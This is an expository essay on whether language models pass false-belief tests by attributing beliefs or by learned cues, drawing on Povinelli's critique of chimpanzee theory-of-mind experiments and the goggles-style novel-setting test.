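# Do language models attribute beliefs or match learned cues? Povinelli's novel-setting test applied to false-belief tasks

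## What is a false-belief test, and what would it mean to pass it by learned cues?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing, wanting and believing, to oneself and others. Researchers usually test for it with a false-belief test, which asks what someone with a mistaken belief will do, think or say. Most children start to pass at around age four. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer many false-belief questions correctly too, but researchers disagree about what this shows. A model may work out what the character in the story believes, or it may rely on learned cues, which are observable features of a scene or text that predict the right answer because they accompanied it in past experience or training.

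Psychologists faced this problem in work on chimpanzees long before language models existed. In *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) called the attribution of mental states a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them can help predict behaviour. They tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had done laboratory tasks for a decade. They showed her short videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas that, for instance, hung too high or lay too far outside the bars. Then they left her with two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on the one problem in which the man had to take cement blocks out of a box.

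Premack and Woodruff thought that Sarah took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. Their alternative explanation was that Sarah, who had spent years reaching and climbing for things in her own cage, might have recognised a familiar sequence and chosen the picture that completed it. They thought both explanations could be true of the same animal, with its expectations coming from associations in highly familiar situations and from a theory in novel ones.

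Sarah's task had another weakness. A man who wants bananas and knows how to get them will do what works, so a subject who ignores his mind and picks whatever would work scores as well as one who considers it. Hedger and Fabricius (2011), in *True Belief Belies False Belief*, recount that the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a remedy in 1978, which was to give the agent a false belief so that the right prediction is a mistaken action.

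The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned that idea into a test for children in 1983. In their story, a boy named Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to another cupboard. The children are asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. The right answer is the first cupboard. The abstract of their paper, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, gives the results for two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the children between four and six and 86% of those between six and nine. When the youngest children err, they tend to choose the place where the chocolate really is.

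### Two routes to the tin

Here is a story with the same structure. Mara puts a key in a tin and leaves the room. While she is out, Otto moves the key to a box. When Mara returns, where will she look for the key first?

The right answer is "the tin", and one way to reach it is to reason about what Mara believes and wants. She put the key in the tin and did not see Otto move it, so she believes it is still there. She wants the key, and people act on what they believe, so she will go to the tin.

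The other, shorter way is to reason that people look for things where they left them, and Mara left the key in the tin, so she will look there. No step in this reasoning concerns what Mara believes. The rule usually holds, and anyone could learn it by watching or reading about people looking for their glasses.

Tracking beliefs and following the rule both lead to the answer "the tin", so we cannot tell from that answer which one produced it. If someone who tracks beliefs and someone who follows the rule would each give this answer 95 times in 100, hearing it does not change the odds between the two. A hundred more stories of the same shape would not help, because both routes lead to the same answer in every one. We need a story in which they lead to different answers.

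Psychologists' standard candidate is the true-belief control, a closely matched version of the task in which the person's belief is correct, so the right answer changes. In this version, Mara watches Otto move the key to the box before she goes out, so when she comes back she should look in the box. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, explain that researchers first devised such controls to check that young children who fail the false-belief story can follow the plot. But the control also detects reliance on the rule that people look for things where they left them. Mara left the key in the tin in both versions, so anyone using that rule answers "the tin" both times and gets the control wrong.

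Unfortunately, the rule is easy to repair by changing it to "people look for an object at the last place they saw it". *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* lists this rule among the rival explanations for babies' apparent success on false-belief tasks. Under the new rule, the answer is the tin if Mara was out of the room and the box if she watched. The table compares this rule with some other ways of answering.

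| What the answerer goes by | Mara is out during the move | Mara watches the move, then leaves and returns |
|---|---|---|
| Where the key is now | box (wrong) | box (right) |
| Where Mara left the key | tin (right) | tin (wrong) |
| Mara cannot see the key when she returns, so she will get it wrong | tin (right) | tin (wrong) |
| Where Mara last saw the key | tin (right) | box (right) |
| Where Mara believes the key is | tin (right) | box (right) |

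The two stories together rule out many explanations that either story alone would allow, but they still cannot distinguish attributing a belief to Mara from tracking where she last saw the object. The repaired rule works about as well with "was facing, with nothing in the way" in place of "saw", so using it need not involve attributing a mental state to Mara, even though "saw" is arguably a mental word. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli based his case against the chimpanzee experiments on substitutions of this sort.

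The shortcut in the table's middle row comes from an ongoing dispute about children. Hedger and Fabricius describe it as two rules: someone who does not see a thing does not know about it, and someone who does not know gets it wrong. A child who applies these rules to Maxi can conclude only that he will go to the wrong cupboard. With just two cupboards, that is also where Maxi falsely believes the chocolate is, so the child answers correctly. Fabricius and a colleague therefore added a third, irrelevant option to the standard tasks. Many five- and six-year-olds who had passed the ordinary version now chose the irrelevant option, though a child who understood the false belief would have no reason to. Four- and five-year-olds also did badly on true-belief controls, as the two rules predict when the character goes away and comes back.

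Schidelko and Rakoczy explain the trouble with the controls differently. Everyone present has watched the object move, so the question is very easy, and a child old enough to wonder why an adult would ask it may suspect a trick. They tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the most telling condition, a single story had one character with a true belief and one with a false belief, which gave the experimenter a reason to ask the true-belief question. A child following either of the two rules should get one of the characters wrong, but the children did well on both.

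William Fabricius objected in 2026 that the youngest children in that condition were at chance on the true-belief question. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) reply in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* that he had counted children who could not yet pass a false-belief test. Among those who could, every age group got at least 75% right. This seems the better analysis, since the puzzle concerns children who pass the false-belief test and then fail the control, although they concede that it was formally exploratory. The evidence now leans towards real belief attribution from about age four. Getting this far took more than twenty years of argument over one shortcut, even though everybody agrees that humans eventually develop a theory of mind.

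### Why a language model might take the shorter route

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe its training in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In the main phase, the model processes huge amounts of text, mostly from the internet, and predicts each token from the ones before it. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human raters' judgements of its output. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before answering.

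*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The main phase covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then trained the models on another 100 billion tokens, selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and afterwards on long documents and on instructions, preferences and reasoning. The institute published all the data, whereas outsiders cannot look up which stories most leading models were trained on.

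If a story like Mara's appears in the training text and reaches the words "she went straight to the", training raises the probability of "tin". This happens whether the model tracks what Mara believes or uses some regularity about people and the places where they leave things, because the adjustment depends only on the prediction. Such regularities are common in text, since novels, news reports and advice columns often describe people going back to where they left something.

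Some of the regularities need not involve people. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) imagine a story in which Anne puts her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

The Maxi story and its best-known descendant, the Sally–Anne task, appear in many textbooks and articles, often with the answer and the explanation attached. Researchers call it contamination when a test item, or a close copy of it, is in a model's training data. Keller and Eisenmann think GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was probably trained on the published theory-of-mind tasks. Changing the names and objects only partly solves the problem. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks (2026)* includes two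 rewritten versions of the Sally–Anne story alongside the original, but still cautions that good scores could come from spurious correlations because the general structure stays the same. Good scores on the story of Mara and Otto could have the same explanation.

None of this shows that language models do rely on learned cues. Keller and Eisenmann warn against inferring a simple mechanism from a simple training objective, and they have a point. A rule about where people leave things will mispredict many sentences in a few trillion tokens, such as those in which a character has had a phone call, is lying, or has read a letter that everyone thinks she burned. A model that kept track of who knows what would predict such passages better, and training favours better prediction. Training therefore favours learning the cues but also learning something more general, and knowing how it works is not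 enough to tell which of them produced a given answer.

### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement over language models comes from treating two different questions as one. The first is whether a model that reads about someone's actions gives the same answers as people do when asked what that person thinks. The second is whether the model reaches its answers from the actions by the same kind of computation that people use.

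Their comparison is with multiplication. A program might store a table of number pairs with their products and look up whatever it is asked. On any problem in the table it matches a person who multiplies. Whenever it fails, its owner can add the missing entry, so the score climbs while the procedure stays exactly as it was. If the only question is whether the program gives the right products, the table is fine. If the question is whether the program has learned to multiply, the table counts for nothing, however long it gets. (People use lookup tables too, as Hu and colleagues note. Few adults calculate seven times eight.)

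They make the same point with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and, if it recognises itself, reaches for its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but nobody would conclude that it recognises itself or need to conclude that the test is worthless for children.

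According to Hu and colleagues, most of the favourable evidence consists of language models matching people's answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence comes from altered stories designed to expose a different underlying computation. On this analysis, the conflicting verdicts can both be right. Hu and colleagues argue that tests of theory of mind should target the underlying computation.

Whether a model attributes beliefs or matches learned cues is likewise a question about its computation, since the two differ only in how the model arrives at the tin as its answer. Psychologists disagree about how people attribute beliefs. Some think we apply a theory of how minds drive behaviour, others that we simulate the other person using our own decision-making, and others that we read mental states more or less directly off visible features. A model could do none of these and still attribute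 a belief, provided that something in its workings represented where Mara thinks the key is and its prediction depended on that representation.

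## Why did Povinelli think ordinary tests could not show that chimpanzees attribute mental states?

Povinelli came to his argument after years of experiments in which his own chimpanzees did badly. He and Timothy Eddy wanted to know whether chimpanzees understand that others see things, which is simpler than understanding that others believe things. *What Young Chimpanzees Know about Seeing* (Povinelli and Eddy, 1996) reported fifteen studies with preschool children and six or seven young chimpanzees. The studies used a gesture chimpanzees already make when they want food, holding out a hand with the palm up.

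### Begging from someone who cannot see

*The Minds of Humans and Apes Are Different Outcomes of an Evolutionary Experiment* (Povinelli, 2001) describes tests in a room divided by a clear plastic panel with holes in it. A person the chimpanzee knew sat or stood behind the panel, to the left or the right. If the chimpanzee reached through the hole in front of that person, it got food and praise. The tests began once all the animals did this reliably. Each session had ten trials, and eight were this easy kind. In the other two, there were two people behind the panel, and only one could see the chimpanzee. In one version, one person wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. In other versions, the person who could not see had a bucket over her head, held her hands over her eyes or had her back turned.

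In the tests with blindfolds, buckets and hands, these chimpanzees begged from the person who could not see them as often as from the one who could. They chose correctly on 98% of the easy trials in between, so they had not lost interest or forgotten the procedure. Their own play also seemed to have prepared them to choose correctly, since they liked to put buckets over their heads and wander about until they bumped into something.

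From the first trial, the chimpanzees did prefer a person facing them to one with her back turned. Povinelli saw two possible reasons. This might be the easiest case of seeing and not seeing, or the training, in which the person who gave food always faced forwards, might have taught the animals to look for the front of a body. To find out which, the experimenters had both people turn their backs while one looked over her shoulder at the chimpanzee, and the chimpanzees chose between them at random.

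The chimpanzees improved with practice. After several more experiments, in which one person held a screen in front of her face, they learned to choose the person whose face was visible, and they then got the over-the-shoulder version right as well. When the experimenters repeated the original tests, the chimpanzees did well on all of them except the blindfolds, where both people show the same amount of face. This suggests that they were responding to how much of the face was visible, not to whether the person could see. They later learned to prefer open eyes to closed ones. Povinelli concluded that they had acquired a ranked set of rules: choose the person whose front is towards you; if that does not settle it, the one whose face is visible; and if that does not either, the one whose eyes are visible.

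The best test of this proposal came when the chimpanzees were eight or nine years old. Thirteen months after the first series, they were back at chance and needed 48 trials with the screens before they began to improve. The experimenters retrained them, which took about 16 trials for many of the problems, and then offered a new choice between a person looking over her shoulder and a person facing forwards with her eyes closed. Only the first person could see. The proposed rules give the front of the body priority over the eyes, so a chimpanzee following them should beg from the person with closed eyes, and the chimpanzees did so on every trial.

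Children found the task easy. Povinelli and Eddy taught two-, three- and four-year-olds to ask for stickers with a similar gesture. Most children, including most of the two-year-olds, chose correctly from the first trial in most or all of the versions they tried.

The choice of the person with closed eyes suggests that chimpanzees do not understand seeing as humans do, but it does not show that they have no concept of seeing at all. Povinelli and Eddy left three possibilities open. Older chimpanzees might do better, chimpanzees might have a concept of attention that they tie to something other than vision, or the understanding of seeing might be unique to humans. The second possibility has some support. *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, a 2008 review by Call and Tomasello, cites a later begging study in which chimpanzees were much more sensitive to whether a person could see them,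 provided that her body faced them and she was in a position to hand over food. A chimpanzee might first look for someone who is ready to give and only then check whether she is looking, in which case it would also beg from a person who faces it with her eyes closed.

### Competing for hidden food

Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello thought the begging task was too strange. Chimpanzees almost always compete for food that one animal can keep for itself, so a helpful human offering some may make little sense to them. Hare, Call and colleagues therefore made chimpanzees compete with each other in the experiments reported in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000). ("Conspecifics" are members of the same species.) A low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The high-ranking chimpanzee took whatever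 food it could see and reach. In the important condition, one piece lay behind a small barrier, where only the low-ranking chimpanzee could see it.

The subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the one in the open. The experimenters gave them a short head start, so they had to choose before they could see where the dominant was going. Call (2001) adds in *Chimpanzee social cognition* that the preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, so the animals were not merely drawn to food beside a barrier.

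The next study looked at what a rival has seen rather than what it can see. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, put a single piece of fruit behind one of two barriers, always on the subordinate's side. The subordinate watched this happen and could see whether the dominant's door was open. In some trials the door was open and the dominant watched too, and in others it was closed. In a further condition, the dominant watched the first hiding, and then the experimenters closed the dominant's door and moved the fruit to the other barrier. The dominant's door was always shut when the subordinate had to choose, so the room looked the same every time.

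Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings of 16 trials each. Eight of the nine got more of the fruit when the dominant had not seen it hidden, and none got less. The result was the same when the fruit was moved without the dominant seeing. Scores did not change over the four sessions, which counts against learning during the experiment. In a second experiment, a dominant watched the fruit being hidden, and the experimenters sometimes then replaced her with one who had not. Seven of eight subordinates got more fruit when competing against the replacement, and none got less. But in a third experiment, with two hidden pieces of which the dominant had seen only one, the subordinates showed no reliable preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues attributed this to a change in the nature of the competition.

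Povinelli's laboratory then tried to repeat the 2000 study in eight experiments with its own seven chimpanzees, now adults (Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli, 2002, *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*). The subordinates again ended up with more hidden than visible food, and the effect was strong. But the dominant takes the visible piece and leaves, so only the hidden piece remains, whatever the subordinate was thinking. The subordinate's first choice is a more informative measure, and it did not show the effect. Some animals tended to approach the hidden piece first, but they did so whether or not the barrier blocked the rival's view.

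The two laboratories also measured "going for" the food differently. Hare's team judged an animal's direction by eye when it was about halfway across the room. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli counted only reaches and touches, because they had seen animals walk straight over a piece of food on their way to the rival's door. Their stricter measure seems better for this purpose. A similar worry applies to how much fruit the subordinates got in the 2001 study, since a dominant who does not know where the food is competes less well even if the subordinate has no idea why. How often the subordinates held back is more useful evidence. They held back significantly more when the dominant had seen the hiding than when her door had stayed closed, but the corresponding difference for the moved fruit was not significant.

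Braeuer, Call and Tomasello later found the preference for hidden food again, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*. They found that the preference depended on the space in which the animals competed, and suggested that the intensity of the competition affects which strategy a chimpanzee uses. This may explain the failed replication. The effect is probably real, though it appears only under some conditions.

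### Why the rival's behaviour is enough

Povinelli's deeper objection would apply even if the effect had appeared in every laboratory. He developed it with the psychologist Jennifer Vonk in two papers, beginning with *Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003). They start from the premise that chimpanzees are good at classifying behaviour. A chimpanzee that sees others with pursed lips and bristling hair can form a general category, "threat display", and expect a charge to follow. Povinelli and Vonk call this a behavioural abstraction, meaning a category of observable behaviour that can be used to predict further behaviour. "Facing the food" is another example.

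Povinelli and Vonk (2004), in *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind*, compare two psychological systems that might explain chimpanzees' social skill. Kristin Andrews, a philosopher and one of their critics, sets out their definitions in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*. The first system consists of a store of representations of particular behaviours and of patterns across them, a network of statistical links among these, and an ability to use the links to predict what another animal will probably do next. Both experience and evolution can supply the contents of the store. The behaviour-only account is the hypothesis that chimpanzees have only this system. The second system adds the ability to reason about mental states to the first, and the mental-state account is the hypothesis that chimpanzees have this larger system.

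The second system includes the first because nobody can observe a mental state. A chimpanzee can conclude that its rival has seen the food only from something it has observed, such as the rival standing at an open door and facing the food. It can then predict what the rival will do in two ways. It can infer that the rival knows where the food is and will therefore go for it, or it can make the same prediction without that inference, because animals that have faced food tend to go for it.

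Let *b* be the behaviour that the chimpanzee observes, *f* the step from that behaviour to a mental state, and *g* the step from the mental state to a predicted action. On the mental-state account, the prediction is *g*(*f*(*b*)). But for any *f* and *g*, there is also a single function *h*, with *h*(*b*) = *g*(*f*(*b*)), that leads directly from the behaviour to the same prediction. An experimenter who records only what the chimpanzee does therefore cannot tell whether it attributed a mental state.

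Applied to the food-competition experiments, the two accounts look like this.

| What the subordinate has watched | Prediction from behaviour alone | What the mental-state account adds |
|---|---|---|
| The dominant faced the food as it went to its present place | She will probably go for it | She saw it, so she knows where it is |
| The dominant's door was closed as the food went to its present place | She is less likely to go for it | She did not see it, so she does not know where it is |
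| The dominant faced the food at first, but her door was closed when it moved | She is less likely to go to its present place | She did not see the move, so she does not know where it is now |
| One dominant faced the food, and another has taken her place | The newcomer is less likely to go for it | The newcomer did not see it, so she does not know where it is |

A subordinate that uses only the middle column will hold back in the first case and go for the food in the other three, and so will one that also uses the last column. Hare and colleagues moved the fruit and swapped the dominant to exclude simpler explanations, and these controls did exclude some, such as that a subordinate is just frightened by having watched a dominant stare at food. They could not exclude the behaviour-only account, because each new control gave the subordinate a new piece of behaviour to go by. Povinelli and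 Vonk wrote that "control will chase control with no end in sight," because they thought any control of the same kind would have this problem.

The argument is weak at the step from noticing a behaviour to knowing what follows it. A subordinate that attributes knowledge must notice that its rival faced the food, but it need not already have learned that animals which have faced food go for it. It could work this out from what the rival knows and wants. The function *h* can always be written down, but a chimpanzee can use it only if learning or evolution has provided it. Some philosophers who think that we understand others by simulating them would go further. Andrews notes that on Alvin Goldman's version, we build up our knowledge of behavioural regularities through simulation, which reverses Povinelli and Vonk's order.

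This reply does not help much with food competition. A chimpanzee that has lived in a group for years has watched others turn towards food and then take it, probably thousands of times, so it has had every chance to learn the shortcut. Povinelli's argument is therefore strongest in the most familiar situations, which was a problem for Hare and colleagues because they tested chimpanzees in competition over food.

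### The trouble with natural settings

Hare and colleagues thought the main advantage of testing chimpanzees in competition for food was that such competition is natural to them. Field observations seemed to support this view. They cite Jane Goodall's report of a chimpanzee that spotted fruit in a tree and avoided taking it, or even looking at it, until the others had left. If chimpanzees outwit one another in the wild but fail tests involving people with buckets over their heads, they may be failing because the tests are artificial.

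Povinelli and Vonk drew the opposite conclusion. A chimpanzee has had the most practice in the situations that make most sense to it, and natural selection has had the longest time to shape specialised responses to them. It is therefore most likely to have a suitable behavioural abstraction ready in those situations. The animal in the tree wants to stop the others from coming to take the fruit. It needs to know that they tend to come when it looks at fruit or reaches for it, and it can know this without thinking about what they believe.

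The two sides were worried about different mistakes. Experimenters who use an unnatural task may miss an ability that chimpanzees have, and those who use a natural task may credit chimpanzees with an ability they don't need to pass it. Failure in an unnatural task and success in a natural one are therefore both poor evidence. Povinelli and Vonk were consistent about this. They wrote that even if the chimpanzees had begged only from people who could see them, this would not have shown that they understood seeing, because they had often watched how others behave with their faces covered.

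### A second system on top of the first

Anyone who doubts these tests still has to explain why chimpanzees seem so much like people. Povinelli's explanation, the reinterpretation hypothesis, is that humans and apes inherited the same system for reasoning about behaviour, and that only humans evolved a further system that reinterprets behaviour in mental terms. Povinelli and Vonk compare this with echolocation, which some bats have and their closest living relatives lack. Biologists don't think this difference threatens the theory of evolution.

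Povinelli (2004), in *Of apes & men*, imagines that the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, about five or six million years ago, was intelligent and learned a great deal about how others behave, but had no notion of a mind. He then supposes that one line of its descendants later acquired such a notion. These descendants would have kept the older system, because without it they would have had no behaviour to interpret. They would still threaten, deceive and make up with one another much as their ancestors did, but they would now also explain this behaviour by what each of them wanted and thought. They would explain similar behaviour in their cousins the same way, whether or not the explanation was true. If this hypothesis were right, the world would look much as it does now.

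A chimpanzee that shares our theory of mind and one that shares only the older system would look alike in ordinary life, so everyday observation favours neither view. The hypothesis therefore depends on the begging experiments, and there are doubts about how far their results generalise. Suddendorf and Whiten, in *Reinterpreting the Mentality of Apes*, point out that Povinelli repeatedly tested the same group. The animals were young, had grown up with one another instead of with their mothers, and would be fed regardless of what they did. Boesch (2020) likewise asks whether seven captive orphans can represent the whole species.

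Suddendorf and Whiten also question what the hypothesis implies about people. Povinelli and his colleagues had suggested that humans often act first and explain the behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions afterwards. A footballer taking a penalty, for example, may send the goalkeeper the wrong way without considering what the goalkeeper thinks. Suddendorf and Whiten reply that this may be automatic only because the player once did it slowly and deliberately, as a learner driver thinks about every gear change. If so, an adult's automatic social skills could have begun in a theory of mind.

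Povinelli's argument about tests could be right even if his reinterpretation hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is a claim about what evolution produced, and new evidence could show that it is wrong. The argument is about what an experimenter can infer from a correct response. Even if chimpanzees do attribute knowledge to their rivals, the food-competition experiments would not show it, because chimpanzees that only kept track of who had faced the food would have behaved the same way.

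### One rule for each experiment?

Call and Tomasello conceded that a rule about behaviour can explain almost any single experiment. But they replied that by 2008 there were many experiments, and that they all supported the same conclusion. They listed ten kinds of study on what chimpanzees understand about goals and sixteen on what chimpanzees understand about seeing, hearing and knowing.

In one set of experiments, chimpanzees competed for food with a person inside a booth, who would pull the food away if she noticed them. They preferred to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one. When the person lowered her head and could only listen, they preferred a silent door to a noisy one from the first trials, having learned about the doors' noises earlier in a different context. In another study, human-raised chimpanzees watched a person switch on a light with his foot. They often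 copied this method if his hands had been free, but mostly used their own hands if his had been full. Call and Tomasello thought it much more plausible that chimpanzees understand what others see, hear and are trying to do than that they follow separate rules about opaque tunnels, noisy doors and full hands.

Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, object that researchers who explain chimpanzees' behavior by a learned rule rarely show that the animals had the experience needed to learn it. Call and Tomasello also warn that the same reasoning would deny that human infants have any understanding of goals or perception, since many of the chimpanzee studies copy infant studies. Povinelli and Vonk had already said that researchers who compare infants and children at different stages of development face a problem with the same structure.

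Call describes how the psychologist Andrew Whiten had made the appeal to simplicity more precise. If a chimpanzee can pick up on four signs that a rival has noticed some food, and can respond in five ways, it would have to learn 20 links to connect each sign separately to each response. It would need only 9 if all four signs fed into one internal state that governed all five responses. Whiten called this state an intervening variable and took it to be something like "she knows". Call liked the structure but not the label, because he thought a chimpanzee could have a general notion of seeing, and use it to solve new problems, without any insight into what seeing is like for the other animal.

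Povinelli answers that this argument compares the mental-state account with the wrong alternative. He and Vonk reject the idea that chimpanzees have only a collection of links from stimulus to response. Their behaviour-only account also has intervening variables, which are the behavioural abstractions. All four signs could feed into a single category, such as "has been facing it with nothing in between", which could govern all five responses with the same 9 links. The mental-state account needs that category too, and adds a mental state to it. Povinelli and Vonk argue that if simplicity is what matters, the behaviour-only account is better. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020), Povinelli still complains that critics mistake his position for behaviourism, even though he credits chimpanzees with abstract and flexible thought.

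This is a good answer to the objection that the behaviour-only account must be a long list of rules, but it is less convincing as an argument that the account is simpler. The silent door has nothing to do with facing, so the category must also cover sounds that a rival is close enough to hear. Other experiments would require it to cover what a rival faced a minute ago and what lies behind an obstacle. A single category that covers all of this, and is linked to all the right responses, does nearly everything that a concept of noticing would do. Povinelli and Vonk accept that a mental state could explain some possible set of results more simply, but they deny that the chimpanzee results are such a set.

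The account's flexibility also makes it hard to refute, as one of Povinelli's own experiments illustrates. He had supposed that chimpanzees follow another's gaze simply by looking along a line from its face until something catches their attention. If so, when a person glanced at the front of an opaque partition, a chimpanzee on the other side should look past it to the back wall. Instead, the chimpanzees went to look round the partition, as if they understood that the person could not see through it. Povinelli suggested that they might have learned from experience how gaze and obstacles interact, but acknowledged that he had not tested this. His explanation may be true, but Tomasello and Call objected to repairs of this kind.

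A behaviour-only account can make predictions that could prove wrong if someone spells it out in advance. The ranked rules for begging were spelled out this way, and they correctly predicted that the chimpanzees would choose a person with her eyes closed over one who was looking at them. But there was no case in which the general account had to make a definite prediction. Such a case would need a regularity that the subject could not have learned by watching others or inherited through evolution. Povinelli and Vonk proposed using an object whose effect on vision a chimpanzee could discover only from its own experience of using it.

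## What is the novel-setting test, and how have apes, infants and ravens done on it?

A novel-setting test has two parts. In the first, the self-experience phase, the subject uses an unfamiliar object and learns how it affects vision, without seeing anyone else use it. In the second, the subject must predict the behaviour of an agent using the same object. Most researchers call this the goggles test, after a proposal that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes made five years before Povinelli and Vonk published theirs.

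### From goggles to buckets

The idea was older than Heyes's proposal too. M. S. Novey wrote a Harvard dissertation in 1975 on how children come to know about others' ability to see. Povinelli and Vonk list it among studies of chimpanzees, but Heyes's *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998) describes it as a study that used goggles with infants, which fits the dissertation's title better. Heyes also credits Gordon Gallup, who devised the mirror test, and Nicholas Humphrey with recommending goggles for this purpose, and she mentions that Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth had done something similar with monkeys. She added a complete procedure for chimpanzees.

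In her plan, the chimpanzees would first learn to cover their eyes with two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. For half the animals, the red pair would be opaque and the blue pair translucent. For the other half, it would be the other way round. The chimpanzees would never see anyone else wearing goggles. Heyes also wanted to be sure that only the rims showed an onlooker which pair was which, so she planned a check with a separate group of chimpanzees. The experimenters would give both pairs the same colour of rim and try to train these animals to tell a person in opaque goggles from a person in translucent ones. If any of them learned to do it, something other than the rims must be giving the difference away. (Suitable goggles do exist. *What is social about social perception research?* describes a see-through pair and an opaque pair, made for experiments with adults,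 whose mirrored lenses look identical from outside.)

The test would use four containers and two trainers. One trainer would leave the room while a third person hid food in a container. Both trainers would then point at a container, and the chimpanzee would get a reward for choosing the one indicated by the trainer who had stayed. Once the animals did this reliably, the experimenters would add occasional trials in which both trainers stayed but wore goggles, only one pair of them translucent, while the third person hid the food. A chimpanzee with a concept of seeing should choose the container indicated by the trainer in the translucent goggles. The animals would get a reward on all of the goggles trials or on none, whatever they chose, so they could not learn the answer from these trials.

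Heyes asked other researchers to look for flaws in this design, and at least one commentator, Gergely Csibra, doubted that passing it would show a mental concept of seeing. Povinelli and Vonk proposed a simpler version in 2003. They imagined a chimpanzee that plays with two buckets, one red and one blue. When she puts the red bucket over her head, everything goes dark, but she can see through the blue one. She then meets two people, each wearing one of the buckets over their head, and may beg from either. The buckets differ only in colour from the outside, so choosing the person in the blue one would suggest that she had used her own experience to work out who could see her.

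Povinelli's chimpanzees had already played with buckets, but they had also watched how others behave with their faces covered. Self-experience is therefore not enough, so Povinelli and Vonk added two conditions.

One condition is that the cue must be arbitrary, such as whether a bucket is red or blue, so that the object's appearance doesn't indicate how it affects vision. If one person instead stood behind a sheet of glass and the other behind a wooden board, a chimpanzee could pass the test without having used either, because it could see a face through the glass and has dealt with solid and see-through things all its life. Evolution may also have prepared it to respond to visible eyes.

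The other condition is that the subject must never have seen others behave in association with the cue. If the chimpanzee had watched a keeper wearing a red bucket walk into a wall, or fail to feed an animal begging in front of him, it could have learned that people in red buckets do not respond. Red would then be a sign of how someone will behave, like a turned back. The test trials can also break this condition. A chimpanzee that gets food whenever it begs from the person in the blue bucket may soon learn to prefer blue, whether or not it understands seeing. The best evidence is therefore its first choices, or choices that earn the same reward either way.

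Together, the two conditions block the shortcut that Povinelli and Vonk had found in the food-competition experiments, where a chimpanzee could predict one behaviour directly from another. The two people behave identically and differ only in a colour that has never accompanied any behaviour. Povinelli and Vonk wrote that if a chimpanzee chose the person in the blue bucket, they "could be highly confident" that it partly represented her as seeing. They offered the buckets as one example of a class of experiments that might escape their objection, though Povinelli later lost this confidence.

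### Begging, gaze-following and stolen food

Vonk and Povinelli tried a version of the begging test using buckets with visors, one opaque and one see-through, and published it in 2011 among preliminary studies of chimpanzees raised by humans. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) report in *The goggles experiment* that the chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from the person who could see them. This adds only a little to the case against chimpanzees. Povinelli's earlier animals had begged at random when one person had an ordinary bucket over her head, so chimpanzees were likely to fail a harder version of the task whether or not they can learn about others from their own experience.

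Human infants had by then passed a version that used gaze-following, the tendency to look where someone else is looking. Karg and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks gave each 18-month-old one of two blindfolds to try. Both looked opaque, but infants could see through the trick one if they held it close to their eyes. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards one of two objects. On each of four trials, infants scored 1 if they first looked at the same object, −1 if they first looked at the other one and 0 if they looked at neither. Infants who had tried the trick blindfold averaged 1.04, compared with 0.12 for those who had tried the opaque one.

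Brief experience with a blindfold changed infants' expectations in both directions, depending on what it had done to their own vision, so they learned more than that cloth blocks sight. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, which models these experiments, explains that 18-month-olds do not ordinarily follow the gaze of an adult in a blindfold, though they do if she wears the same band around her forehead. Those who had tried the trick blindfold did follow the blindfolded adult's gaze. Twelve-month-olds ordinarily follow it without any such experience. Meltzoff and Brooks let one group of 12-month-olds try an opaque blindfold, and most of that group stopped. A second group, which had tried a blindfold with a window in it, and a third, which had tried nothing, kept looking where the adult turned.

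Karg and colleagues copied this procedure as closely as they could with 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. They replaced the blindfolds with face masks shaped like hand mirrors, with yellow or blue frames. Some masks held an opaque sheet and others held fly screen, which looked solid from outside but which the animal could see through up close. For eight minutes, an experimenter held one kind of mask between the chimpanzee's eyes and some fruit or toys. She then held a mask over her own face and turned towards one of two toys for seven seconds. In the test she always used an opaque mask, whichever kind the animal had experienced, so she could not give away the answer by behaving like someone who could see. Each chimpanzee took the test twice, on consecutive days, once after experiencing each kind of mask.

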